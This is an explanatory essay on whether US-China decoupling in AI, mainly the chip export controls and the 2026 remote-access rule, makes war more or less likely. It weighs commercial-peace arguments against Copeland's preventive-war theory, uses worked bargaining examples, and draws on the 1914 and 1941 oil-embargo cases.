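# Whether decoupling in AI between the United States and China raises or lowers the risk of war

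## What is being decoupled, and what "risk of war" means here

The United States and China are the two leading countries in artificial intelligence, and until recently they developed it with much of the same equipment, software and staff. American firms designed the processors on which Chinese companies trained their models, many Chinese students attended American graduate programmes, and investors in each country funded start-ups in the other. Since October 2022 the US government has cut many of these ties, chiefly by restricting chip exports. China has responded with its own restrictions and is trying to do without American suppliers. Governments and scholars disagree about whether this makes war between the two countries more likely, and some of them are referring to different ties and different kinds of war.

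Decoupling is the deliberate reduction of economic, technical or scientific ties between two countries. In *On Decoupling*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Bateman (2020) preferred the term "disentanglement" because separating the two countries' technologies would break many connections and risk effects that nobody can foresee. In *U.S.-China Technological "Decoupling"*, Bateman (2022) wrote that a partial separation was "well underway", and he thought the US government was more likely to cut too much than too little.

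Other writers use "decoupling" for the result rather than the policy. Stanford University's *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* applies it to the growing separation of two technical ecosystems, whatever the cause. In a guest post for the Internet Governance Project, two doctoral students at the University of Manchester divide that separation into falling collaboration, falling dependence and diverging technical paths. The distinction matters here because arguments about trust and communication concern collaboration, while arguments about the cost of war concern dependence. The two can change separately, as when two countries stop writing papers together but one still buys the other's chips.

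De-risking is narrower than decoupling, because it means cutting only the ties judged dangerous and keeping the rest. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, popularized the term in a March 2023 speech. In it, she called decoupling neither viable nor in Europe's interest, according to DW's *Von der Leyen outlines EU's position on China* (2023). The Japan Times (2023) described de-risking as reducing excessive reliance on China in key fields while still working with Beijing on matters such as climate change. In AI, dangerous ties are hard to separate from the rest because the same processor can rank shopping results or help design a weapon.

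### The ties, layer by layer

Chips and the tools for making them are the layer that governments fight over most. Training a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability of its day, takes many thousands of specialised processors. The American company Nvidia designs the best known of these, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and the Dutch firm ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Chip designers also depend on software from two American firms, Cadence and Synopsys. Each of these goods and services is a chokepoint, meaning that one side supplies it and the other cannot soon replace it.

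A company that cannot buy chips can rent compute, the processing power used to train and run models, over a network. A developer in Beijing can therefore use a data centre in Malaysia without any chips entering China. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that served Chinese customers in this way, came under criminal investigation on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips into China, the Associated Press reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026).

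AI models also cross the border in both directions. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open model in early 2025, the University System of Georgia banned its app and a US senator proposed a bill to decouple American AI from China, according to the Internet Governance Project post. In October 2026 Washington ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using AI products and services from Chinese companies. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reported the Chinese commerce ministry's objection that those products are safe and reliable.

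Since January 2025, a US Treasury rule has also barred American investors from some Chinese ventures in semiconductors, quantum computing and AI, and required them to report others. The Manchester students describe fewer joint research projects, workshops and agreements to share patents, though they give no counts.

In the last layer, the United States depends on China. China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in the magnets of motors and disk drives, and its 2025 export restrictions were a reminder that the United States also has suppliers it cannot soon replace. Dependence within AI is uneven too. By the Manchester students' measure, China relies on American work in basic machine-learning techniques, while in robotics the United States relies on Chinese manufacturing.

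### The chip rules, 2022 to mid-2026

Export controls are rules that require a government licence to sell or transfer listed goods, software or know-how abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the US Commerce Department, writes them for goods with both civilian and military uses. On 7 October 2022 it released its first broad set aimed at China's AI and chip industries. The package covered advanced computing chips, chipmaking equipment and supplies for supercomputers, according to the Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Chinese buyers could no longer ordinarily obtain Nvidia's two leading AI processors, the A100 and H100.

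Many of the later changes to the controls were meant to close workarounds. Nvidia designed slower versions of its chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, and in October 2023 the Bureau extended the controls to those. It also made the licence requirement depend on the buyer's nationality, so that a Chinese company could not avoid it by taking delivery in another country.

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued two more rules on 2 December 2024. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024), they targeted China's ability to make advanced chips at home, and the Bureau added 140 organisations to its Entity List, a register of foreign parties that exporters need a licence to supply with listed goods. One of the rules, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*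 (2024), widened American jurisdiction over goods made abroad with American technology. That month's measures also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor.

In the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have sorted countries into tiers and required licences for advanced chips worldwide. It also placed the first control on the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of the most capable closed models. Industry and allied governments protested. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*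 (2025).

The United States loosened its controls on chip exports to China in January 2026. Until then, officials had reviewed applications to sell advanced chips there under a "presumption of denial", which meant they refused nearly all of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from 15 January, moved Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second and total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 1,980 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800.

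The conditions are demanding. The seller must certify that the Chinese order will not delay any American order, and that shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American customers have received. An independent laboratory must test the chips in the United States before export. The buyer must screen all remote users.

Oddly, the presumption of denial still applied to Chinese-owned companies outside China, so a firm might be allowed to buy H200s for use in Shanghai while its subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur would probably be refused. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) summarises guidance of 31 May 2026 confirming that such subsidiaries need a licence wherever they operate.

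### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Rented compute had stayed outside all of this. The law firm Wiley Rein traces the gap, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), to a 2009 opinion in which the Bureau held that providing computing power over a network was no export, a position it repeated in 2014. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows the gap without closing it. (The US government now writes "super intelligence" where it used to write "artificial intelligence", by executive order, so that phrase in the rule means AI in general.)

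Reports differ on when the rule took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) is dated 15 November, and the Associated Press wrote on 16 November that the rule took effect immediately. But the rule's text ties its start to publication in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms was on 19 November. Existing data centres have longer to comply.

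| Part of the rule | What it requires | Main exemption | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chips for data centres anywhere | A licence, if the sender knows the centre will supply more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country, or in Macau | Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media | 19 November 2026 |
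| Data centres that already served such companies | A licence to continue, or "future export restrictions" | Recommender systems, though how the exemption applies here needs legal advice | Within 90 days, so by 17 February 2027 |
| Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | A licence, because of the risk of diversion | Companies with American headquarters or parents, if the exporter files reports | 19 November 2026 |
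| Chip factories and packagers | Fewer ways to show that an advanced chip from certain countries' designers is not a controlled data-centre chip | Designers outside the affected countries | 19 November 2026 |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Formal repeal of most of it, including the control on model weights | Two parts stay: a licence exception for advanced-chip manufacturing, and the worldwide reach of the controls on advanced chips made abroad with American technology | 19 November 2026 |

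A separate clause gives some shipments already on their way 30 days' grace, and the public may comment until 19 January 2027.

The threshold of 12 million TPP is low. It equals about 760 H200s, compared with the tens of thousands of chips used to build a frontier model, and operators must count linked sites that work as one as a single cluster. But officials will review applications to serve Chinese customers case by case, with no presumption of denial. How much rented compute China loses therefore depends on how officials use that discretion, which nobody can yet observe.

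They will use it under diplomatic pressure. According to ABC News, the rule came out the day President Trump left for Asia, expecting to meet Xi Jinping for the third time that year, and Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have held back earlier restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. China's foreign ministry called the new rule economic coercion that went against understandings between the two sides, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted.

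### China's own moves, and the trade that remains

Beijing wanted to rely less on foreign chips well before 2022. Its 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, included semiconductors among the imports to replace, and in May 2024 the state set up the third round of a national chip fund with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the authorities had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Decoupling therefore comes from Beijing as well as Washington, and a Chinese official may forbid a purchase even where the January 2026 rule permits the sale.

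Ordinary trade between the two countries has shrunk but is still very large. The US Census Bureau recorded about $580 billion of goods traded in 2024 and about $415 billion in 2025, a fall of more than a quarter in a year of tariff disputes. AI chip sales are small by comparison. Nvidia's revenue from China was about $17 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025. If trade restrains war by making it expensive, cutting off chips alone removes only a little of that restraint, and the tariffs have probably removed more.

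### Three kinds of risk

The risk most people have in mind is a deliberate attack, in which one government decides it will do better by fighting than by keeping the peace. In the usual scenario for the United States and China, China tries to take Taiwan, the self-governing island it claims, and American forces defend it.

War can also grow out of a crisis in which neither government wants it, as each escalates in the hope that the other will back down. In March 1996, China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan before the island's presidential election, and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups towards the island. Neither side escalated further, but the forces each had put in place would have made it easy to do so.

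The danger can also start with an accident or a misreading that no leader chose. In April 2001, a US Navy surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for eleven days while diplomats negotiated the wording of a letter of regret.

Decoupling need not move all three in the same direction. Trade and supply matter most when a government is contemplating an attack, because it weighs what it would lose. After a collision at sea, it matters more whether officials answer the phone and believe what they are told. A policy could therefore make a planned invasion less attractive but a crisis in the South China Sea more dangerous.

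### War as a failed bargain

Most of the arguments about trade and war share reasoning that the political scientist James Fearon set out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Because war destroys lives and wealth, some division of whatever two states dispute should leave both better off than fighting over it. The question is why they sometimes fail to agree on one.

Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and war would cost each of them 15. Each can expect 50 minus 15, or 35, from fighting. Each will accept any deal that gives it at least 35, so both will accept any split that gives A between 35 and 65. In general, if A wins with probability *p* and the two sides' costs are *a* and *b*, both will accept any deal that gives A between 100*p* − *a* and 100*p* + *b*. The width of that range is *a* + *b*, the total cost of the war.

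If the two states also trade, and war would destroy trade worth 10 to each, each side's loss from fighting rises to 25 and the range of deals both prefer to war widens to run from 25 to 75. Decoupling removes that trade and shrinks the range from 50 points to 30. Even with no trade at all, there are still deals that both states prefer to fighting, so on this account lost trade cannot cause a war by itself. It does leave fewer such deals, which matters once something else has gone wrong.

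Fearon named two main things that go wrong, and gave less weight to a third, a prize that nobody can divide. One of the main two is misjudged resolve. A state knows how much pain it will bear, but its rival can only guess, and the state has every reason to exaggerate. Say A is unsure whether war would cost B 15 or only 5. Without trade, A can safely demand 55, which B accepts either way, or gamble on 65, which B accepts only if its cost is 15; otherwise it fights. The gamble is worth taking if A thinks the chance of the higher cost is above two in three. With trade, the safe demand is 65 and the gamble is 75. The possible gain is still 10, but war now costs A more, so A should gamble only if it thinks that chance is above four in five.

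Trade can therefore make a state more careful as well as widen the range of deals. This result assumes that both sides know what the trade is worth to B. If A also has to guess at that, it becomes less certain of B's breaking point, which removes some of the benefit.

The other failure is a commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides prefer to war falls through because one of them cannot be trusted to keep it once it is stronger. It does not involve misjudgement. A state that expects to be weaker in ten years may refuse a fair split today because it thinks its rival will then reopen the terms.

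Chip controls reduce trade, which leaves both countries with slightly less to lose from a war. But their main purpose is to limit China's future strength, so they also directly affect the commitment problem by shifting the expected balance of power. That shift could ease American fears of being overtaken, but it could also give Beijing a reason to act before it falls behind.

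## The case that economic and technical ties restrain war

People who think decoupling makes war more likely usually start from what political scientists call the commercial peace, the old idea that countries which profit from each other have more to lose by fighting. It depends on interdependence, which means that both sides would lose something if they broke off exchange. On this view, each tie that Washington or Beijing cuts removes a reason for caution, while their quarrels over Taiwan and the South China Sea remain.

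The British writer Norman Angell gave the idea its best-known form shortly before the First World War. He argued that Europe's bankers, merchants and investors had so much at stake that governments could not fight without wrecking the economy they depended on. According to geopolitique.eu's *The Decoupling Dialectic* (2023), Angell thought the 1905 Franco-German crisis over Morocco had proved him right, because fear of a financial panic kept it from becoming a war. Europe went to war in 1914, and scholars still disagree about whether that refuted him.

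### What fighting would cost

The opportunity cost of war is the trade and investment a state would lose by fighting. A government that expects war to cut off its export markets and imported components has a reason to settle for less than it wants.

Morrow (1999), in *How Could Trade Affect Conflict?*, complicated this argument by pointing out that trade makes both sides less willing to fight. A state considering a dispute becomes more cautious, but it also expects its target to give way more easily, so it has more to gain from making a demand. Morrow concluded that trade could make disputes either more or less likely.

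Gartzke, Li and Boehmer (2001), in *Investing in the Peace*, make a similar point with numbers. As in the earlier example, A and B dispute a prize, here worth $100, and each has an even chance of winning a war. War would cost A $20. It would cost B between $0 and $40, with every amount equally likely, and only B knows how much. A makes one offer, and B either accepts it or fights. They calculate that A offers $30 and that B fights if its cost is below $20, which happens half the time. If peace also brings each state $10 from trade, A knows B has more to lose and cuts its offer to $20, so the chance of war is still one half even with the trade.

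Polachek and Xiang (2008), in *How Opportunity Costs Decrease the Probability of War*, found a mistake in this argument. Without trade, A's best offer is $40 because A can then expect $52.50 instead of $50, even though B fights one time in four. With trade, A's best offer is still $40, but B now accepts it whatever its costs, so the chance of war falls from a quarter to zero. A is also more careful because it too would lose its trade.

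If only B profits from the trade, A cuts its offer from $40 to $35, and the chance of war falls to one in eight. One-sided dependence therefore still makes war less likely in this model, but the dependent state gets worse terms.

This is a better answer to Gartzke and colleagues than to Morrow. The model begins with a demand from A, so it does not explain how often states make demands. Trade might increase the number of crises while reducing the share that end in war.

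War also may not end trade. States often keep trading with their enemies, as Foreign Affairs' *The Paradox of Wartime Commerce* points out. But trade in advanced AI chips would probably stop, since the United States restricts it even in peacetime.

### Market losses as a signal

Morrow argued, as did Gartzke and colleagues, that ties can also prevent war by giving governments a credible way to show resolve. Governments exaggerate their resolve, so cutting off profitable business is more convincing than words, because a government that was bluffing would rather keep the money. Its rival learns that it is serious and makes a better offer before anyone has moved troops. States with no business to cut have fewer peaceful ways to send this kind of costly signal.

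Gartzke and colleagues argue that a tie can restrain war only if governments can interrupt it and the interruption hurts both sides. They compare a government that hurts only itself to a man who cuts off his own arm before bargaining with someone who still has two. He proves that he is determined but weakens his bargaining position.

Their main example is the Agadir crisis of 1911. France sent troops to Fez, the Moroccan capital, and Germany demanded compensation. When talks broke down, France and Britain began withdrawing funds from German banks. By September the German currency was in danger, and in November Germany accepted a French protectorate over Morocco. Their other example is the Suez crisis of 1956. On 5 November, after Britain and France had attacked Egypt, the US government began selling pounds and threatened to block Britain's access to its reserves at the International Monetary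 Fund. Britain ordered a ceasefire the next day.

Neither case is a clear example of signalling. If French bankers called in their loans because they were frightened, the withdrawal hurt Germany but revealed nothing about the French government's resolve. At Suez the United States put pressure on a dependent ally while giving up fairly little itself, which looks more like coercion than signalling. Polachek and Xiang add that signalling itself requires opportunity costs, since others learn little from a state that gives up something worthless.

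A more recent contest stayed economic. In 2025 the Trump administration threatened new tariffs, China restricted exports of rare earths, and Washington backed off, as the Concord Monitor reported. Without that trade, Beijing would have had to find another way to show it was serious. Washington can likewise show resolve by stopping chip sales to China, but it can do so only once. If earlier presidents have already stopped them, a president facing a blockade of Taiwan will have few sales left to cut off.

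### Production across borders, and the people who profit from peace

The arguments so far concern what a state loses by fighting, but Stephen Brooks, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, has examined what it could gain. *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* (Brooks 1999) described four changes in how companies organise production and concluded that conquering an advanced economy yields much less than it once did. An army could dig coal from a captured coalfield, but a modern factory carries out only one stage of a production process, and the companies that run the other stages can refuse to supply it.

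Brooks's book *Producing Security* extends the argument to weapons technology and regional integration. *Introduction to Producing Security* (Brooks, 2007) finds that the spread of multinational production is a significant force for peace among the great powers but makes relations among developing countries somewhat worse.

The argument about conquest applies well to AI. A plant that makes advanced processors needs Dutch machines, American software and engineers who may leave. Captured data centres would keep running, but their new owner would have trouble replacing the chips. A government that wants a rival's model can try to steal the file, which is much cheaper than an invasion. Self-sufficiency would weaken this restraint, because a state that can run a captured chip factory with its own tools and staff has more to gain by capturing it. Export controls work against the restraint Brooks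 describes to the extent that they push China to build those tools.

Companies that earn money abroad also have reason to lobby against policies that endanger those earnings. The political scientist Etel Solingen argues that such groups in neighbouring countries can strengthen one another until their governments want to take less from each other by force. But Paul Papayoanou, as summarised by Gartzke and colleagues, warns that if business interests restrain only the state that is content with the status quo, a challenger may conclude that this state will not resist.

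In AI, companies have conflicting interests in trade between the United States and China. Nvidia has lobbied to keep selling to China, while Huawei, which designs competing processors, gains customers whenever those sales stop. Ending the sales therefore weakens companies that benefit from the trade and strengthens their competitors who benefit from its absence, which may make the policy hard to reverse.

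### Christensen on East Asia

Thomas Christensen, a political scientist at Columbia University, has made the fullest recent case that these restraints work on China. In 1993 his colleague Aaron Friedberg had described East Asia as ripe for rivalry. China was rising, several governments claimed the same islands, memories of past wars were bitter, and the region's economies had few links with one another. Yet Christensen (2023), in *Mutually Assured Disruption*, could write that no two states there had fought a war since China invaded Vietnam in 1979. (Thailand and Cambodia have since fought along their border, in 2025.)

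Christensen thinks production networks are one major reason that economic ties restrain war. After China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, companies increasingly made a single product in several Asian countries. He draws on Helen Milner, who observed in 1988 that firms with foreign suppliers had stopped asking for tariffs because tariffs would raise their own costs. Christensen applies this reasoning to military disputes, arguing that a war between China and Japan over the Senkaku or Diaoyu islands, or a war across the Taiwan Strait, would break the supply chains that China's own exporters depend on.

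Christensen admits that it is hard to prove why a war did not happen, so he offers two cases in which Beijing had reason to act but held back. Beijing has wanted to punish Taiwan's government since 2016, but it has mostly sanctioned goods such as fruit and soft drinks. About 70 per cent of Taiwan's exports to the mainland are electronics and telecommunications goods, which Chinese manufacturers need. China also had strong reasons to arm Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, but it had not done so on any significant scale when he wrote. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, had warned that Washington could cripple Chinese chipmakers, including producers of ordinary chips, if they supplied Russia.

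These cases are good evidence that Beijing avoids economic harm when the stakes are moderate, but weaker evidence about war. Beijing will not ban Taiwanese circuit boards to make a political point, but it might still accept far greater losses to take Taiwan. American alliances and nuclear weapons could also explain much of the long peace, and Christensen himself says that military deterrence remains necessary.

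Christensen's objection to broad decoupling rests on the economist Thomas Schelling's distinction between brute force, which weakens an opponent however it behaves, and coercion, which threatens a harm the opponent can avoid by behaving differently. Coercion therefore works only if the opponent believes that good behaviour will be rewarded. Christensen classes the October 2022 chip embargo as brute force, because no change in Chinese policy would lift it. Raimondo's warning was coercion, and it carried weight because Chinese factories were still buying American equipment. If Washington cut off the whole Chinese chip industry regardless of what Beijing did, it would have nothing left to threaten, and Beijing would have less reason to stay out of Ukraine or leave Taiwan alone.

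Christensen accepts some restrictions, including the embargo on the most advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, as long as it stays narrow. He notes that the United States withheld machinery for making jet engines even when relations were good. He also wants importers to buy from more than one country and allies to be able to retaliate jointly against Chinese economic pressure. He worries about the chip embargo because chips go into so many products that many Chinese see it as an attempt to hold back their whole economy.

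By his test, the controls have moved in the wrong direction since 2022. They cover more, and even the January 2026 rule that reopened some sales does not make them conditional on how China treats its neighbours. Ordinary trade matters more to his argument. It was still at or near a record in 2022 and fell steeply in 2025.

### Which AI ties are large enough

Most ties in AI are too small, or too hard to interrupt, to restrain either government by themselves. Nvidia's annual revenue from China was well under a tenth of one per cent of American economic output, and no president would give up a war aim to save it.

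American AI chips are worth more to China than their price, because Chinese laboratories train models more slowly without them. But the Chinese government already keeps foreign chips out of state-funded data centres, so the fear of losing them is unlikely to deter it from war.

Rented compute is easier to cut off than chips, because an operator can close an account in minutes, while a delivered chip keeps working. It could give Washington real influence over Chinese AI companies if much of their work ran on foreign machines. But the suppliers who would lose most from a cutoff are data-centre owners, many of them in Southeast Asia, so a cutoff would be weak evidence of American resolve. Open models provide no such leverage, because no government can take back the weights once a company in either country has downloaded them. The prospect of losing joint research would do little to deter war,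 whatever its effect on trust.

The economic ties large enough to help restrain war are mostly outside AI or in its supply chain. They include rare earths and Taiwan's chip factories, which electronics companies in both countries depend on. The largest is China's trade with the rich economies as a group. In *Steve Brooks and Ben Vagle on U.S.-China Economic Competition* (2025), a Lawfare podcast, Brooks and his co-author Vagle estimated that a wartime cut-off by the United States and its allies together would hurt China five to eleven times as much as it hurt the United States. If the United States acted alone, the short-term losses would be much more even. Both men oppose large-scale decoupling in peacetime. Their figures suggest that tariffs on allies, or a quarrel with them over chip rules, could weaken the restraint on Beijing more than the loss of Nvidia's Chinese sales would.

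### The war of 1914

Sceptics of the theory that trade makes war less likely point to the First World War. Britain and Germany went to war in 1914, although in 1913 Germany accounted for about 10 per cent of Britain's trade and Britain for about 12 per cent of Germany's.

Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Trading on Preconceptions*, reply that one war is a poor test of a theory about probabilities, and they also look at crises in the four decades before 1914. Britain and France nearly fought over Siam in 1893 and the upper Nile in 1898, and France and Germany confronted each other over Morocco in 1905 and 1911, but all four crises ended in a settlement. In the Balkans, where states traded much less with one another, disputes led to war in 1876, 1885, 1897, 1912 and 1913. The fighting in 1914 also began there, between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, whose trade with each other had collapsed after a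 tariff dispute in 1906.

That explains the Balkan war better than it explains the world war. In Gartzke and Lupu's figures, Germany and Russia traded more with each other than any other pair of countries did, and Germany accounted for 45 per cent of Russia's total trade. Yet their decisions to back their allies spread the war. Gartzke and Lupu argue that because both countries had so much to lose, their threats to fight were hard to believe, so they tried to make them believable by binding themselves more closely to Austria-Hungary and Serbia. Each had also seen the other back down before and expected it to do so again. If this is right, trade helped to prevent several wars but also made governments too confident that the next crisis would end without one. Gartzke and Lupu conclude that 1914 is weak evidence against the view that trade restrains war, but they do not claim to have proved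 that it restrained anyone.

The historian William Mulligan argues in *The Fraying Bonds of Peace* (2026) that economic ties helped keep the peace among the great powers but later contributed to its end. In his account, fear of financial ruin restrained these powers for four decades. But loans, shipping and telegraph lines were also instruments of power, and Britain and France used them best. Leaders in Germany, Italy, Austria-Hungary and Russia found they could not protect their interests this way, and between autumn 1911 and spring 1914 they turned to armaments and ultimatums.

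Germany responded to the flight of French capital during the Agadir crisis partly by enlarging its army, according to *Did globalisation cause the First World War?*, Engelsberg Ideas' review of Mulligan's book. The financial pressure that settled the dispute over Morocco thus contributed to the arms race that followed. In AI, the United States and its allies hold most of the chokepoints, so China's position is closer to Germany's in 1911 than to Britain's.

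## The case that being cut off gives a state reasons to fight early

Germany's turn to armaments after 1911 fits a theory that Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, set out in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) and extended in a second book in 2024. Copeland thinks trade can prevent war or help to cause it, depending on a state's trade expectations, which are its forecast of its future access to markets and goods. A state that relies on foreign trade has good reason to behave moderately while it expects the trade to continue. If it comes to expect that others will shut it out, that reliance makes it dangerous, because its leaders foresee decline and may prefer to fight while the state is still strong.

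### How the theory works

Copeland measures a country's dependence on trade by adding two losses, as he explains in his reply to reviews of his 2015 book in McAllister, Fordham and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (2016). For example, a country might produce 100 without trade and 110 with it. Its industries specialise when it trades, so if its partner then cuts it off, output falls to 85. Copeland counts the full drop of 25 from 110 to 85, whereas scholars who see trade as a restraint on war count only the gain of 10, and those who see it as a weakness count only the drop from 100 to 85.

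Those 25 points can make the country cautious or aggressive, depending on what its leaders expect about future trade. Germany traded heavily before 1914, but in Copeland's account its leaders believed other powers were preparing to exclude it from trade. The United States and the Soviet Union traded very little in 1972, yet the prospect of more trade improved their relations for two years.

Patrick Shea, one of the reviewers, objects that a country could rebuild its old industries after a cut-off and return to its earlier level of 100. Copeland replies that this helps little if rebuilding takes five years and its rivals have meanwhile reached 115, 120 and 130. The leaders in his theory care about security rather than welfare, so they worry about their country's position relative to others.

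Copeland tested the theory on 40 periods of crisis, war or reconciliation among great powers between 1790 and 1991. By his count, it helps explain 26 of them, while the argument that trade restrains war helps explain only three. Benjamin Fordham, another reviewer, points out that choosing cases this way favours the theory. When trade keeps two countries at peace, there is no crisis to study, and the list leaves out cases such as Britain and the United States after 1896. This is a serious objection to the comparison, but it does not refute Copeland's account of any particular war.

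### Why a declining state may not wait

A preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker later, results from the commitment problem that Fearon described. Powell (2006) worked out in *War as a Commitment Problem* when that problem leads to war.

In a simple example, two states dispute a prize worth 100 in each of two periods. One state is declining, and would win a war with probability 0.7 now but only 0.3 later. War reduces its payoff by 15, and the winner keeps the prize. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 200 − 15, or 125. If it waits, its rival can give it at most the whole prize now, which is worth 100. In the next period, the rival only has to match what the declining state could get by fighting then, which is 0.3 × 100 − 15, or 15. Waiting is therefore worth at most 115, which is less than 125, so the declining state fights now.

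Both would do better with a fair split. If war also costs the rival 15, it can expect only 45 from fighting now. An agreement that gave the declining state 70 in each period would leave it with 140 and the rival with 60. But once the second period arrives, the rival has no reason to hand over 70 when 15 will do. (The example assumes that the rival drives a hard bargain. If the declining state could still get more than 25 in the second period, it would wait.)

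Suppose the declining state also expects 30 from trade at the end of the second period, and that a war in either period would destroy that trade. Fighting now is then worth 95, while waiting is worth 100. A later war would leave the declining state worse off than getting nothing, so its rival can take the whole prize in the second period without a fight. The trade weakens the declining state's later bargaining position, but it prevents war. If the rival has already cut the trade, the declining state no longer risks losing it by fighting. Fighting is again worth 125 and waiting 115, so the declining state fights.

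Copeland focuses mainly on cases where trade still flows but may not last. If the rival cuts off trade after the first period, a declining state that waited gets 100 and then 15, minus the lost 30, for a total of 85. It would have got 95 by fighting at once. So it will fight if it thinks the chance of a cut-off is above one in three, even though trade has not yet stopped.

Fordham argues that Copeland has just improved the older argument about the opportunity cost of war, by counting the trade a state expects rather than the trade it has. The example supports him on the 30. But the fall from 0.7 to 0.3 is an assumption of the example, and an embargo on a strategic good can cause such a fall. Cutting off a country's oil can therefore give it a reason to fight early, in addition to removing a reason for peace, as cutting off its shoe imports would.

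The shift in power has to be large and fast to cause a war. In Powell's version with many periods and patient states, war destroys a fraction *d* of the prize, and the declining state fights if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than *d*/(1 − *d*). If war would destroy a tenth of the prize, a fall of about 11 percentage points is enough. If it would destroy half, no fall is large enough. A nuclear war between the United States and China would destroy far more than half, so preventive war makes sense for either country only if its leaders expect the fighting to stay limited.

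### Japan's oil, 1940 and 1941

Copeland gives most attention to Japan, which attacked the United States in December 1941 after losing its supply of American oil, which made up most of its oil imports. In autumn 1941, Time magazine reported that Japan imported 93 per cent of its oil and two-thirds of the raw materials for its steel.

Washington reduced its exports to Japan in stages. It let the two countries' commercial treaty lapse in January 1940, restricted aviation fuel and the best scrap metal in July, and stopped all sales of scrap iron and steel in the autumn, after Japanese troops had entered northern Indochina. It still allowed sales of ordinary oil, and Japan hoped to buy more from the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia. According to *Japanese Monograph No. 150*, part of a series that former Japanese officers wrote for the US Army, the navy staff had made only an extremely rough study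 of war with the United States and Britain by March 1941.

The Dutch talks failed in June, and in July Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, from which they could threaten the Indies. According to JACAR, Japan's online archive of official records, the United States responded by freezing Japanese assets and then banning oil exports. President Roosevelt may not have planned to go that far. According to The Globalist's *The Day That Lives in Infamy*, Dean Acheson, a State Department official, turned the freeze into a full embargo while Roosevelt was away. Roosevelt let it stand because he feared looking like an appeaser.

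At the end of July the navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, told the emperor that Japan's oil would last two years, or eighteen months in a war. The United States was also building a much larger fleet, so both oil and naval strength were turning against Japan. Copeland estimates in Bloomberg's *How a Trade War With China Could Become a Hot War* (2025) that the embargo was causing Japan to decline by about 20 per cent a year.

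At a meeting with the emperor on 6 September, Japan's ministers and commanders agreed to be ready for war by the end of October while continuing to negotiate, according to JACAR's *The 6th Imperial Conference*. If diplomacy showed no prospect of success by early October, Japan would "forthwith decide upon war", as translated in the University of Virginia Law Library's *Decision Following the Imperial Conference of September 6, 1941*. They were not confident of winning. In August the government's own Total War Research Institute had concluded that Japan would lose, according to *Momentum to War* (2026) on the history blog Friar Musings.

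At a meeting of five ministers on 12 October, the foreign minister still saw room for an agreement, JACAR records. But the war minister, Hideki Tojo, refused to withdraw Japanese troops from China. The government fell within days and Tojo became prime minister.

On 5 November the head of the planning board presented the oil figures. Japan had 8.4 million kilolitres in store and would use about 5 million a year in a war. The captured Indies and Japan's own wells and synthetic fuel plants would together supply 0.85 million in the first year, 2.6 million in the second and 5.3 million in the third. After setting aside a minimum reserve, Japan would have 150,000 kilolitres to spare at the end of the second year. A long delay would have used up far more than that, so if Japan was going to fight for the oil, it had to start soon. On 26 November Washington again asked Japan to leave China and Indochina.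 Japan's leaders approved war on 1 December, and the navy attacked Pearl Harbor six days later.

### The war that came before the embargo

Many historians think this account begins too late. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and invaded the rest of China in 1937. The American sanctions were largely a response to that war and to Japan's moves into Indochina, and Japan could probably have regained its oil by withdrawing. On this view, Japan was already an aggressor before the embargo and lost its oil because it would not stop.

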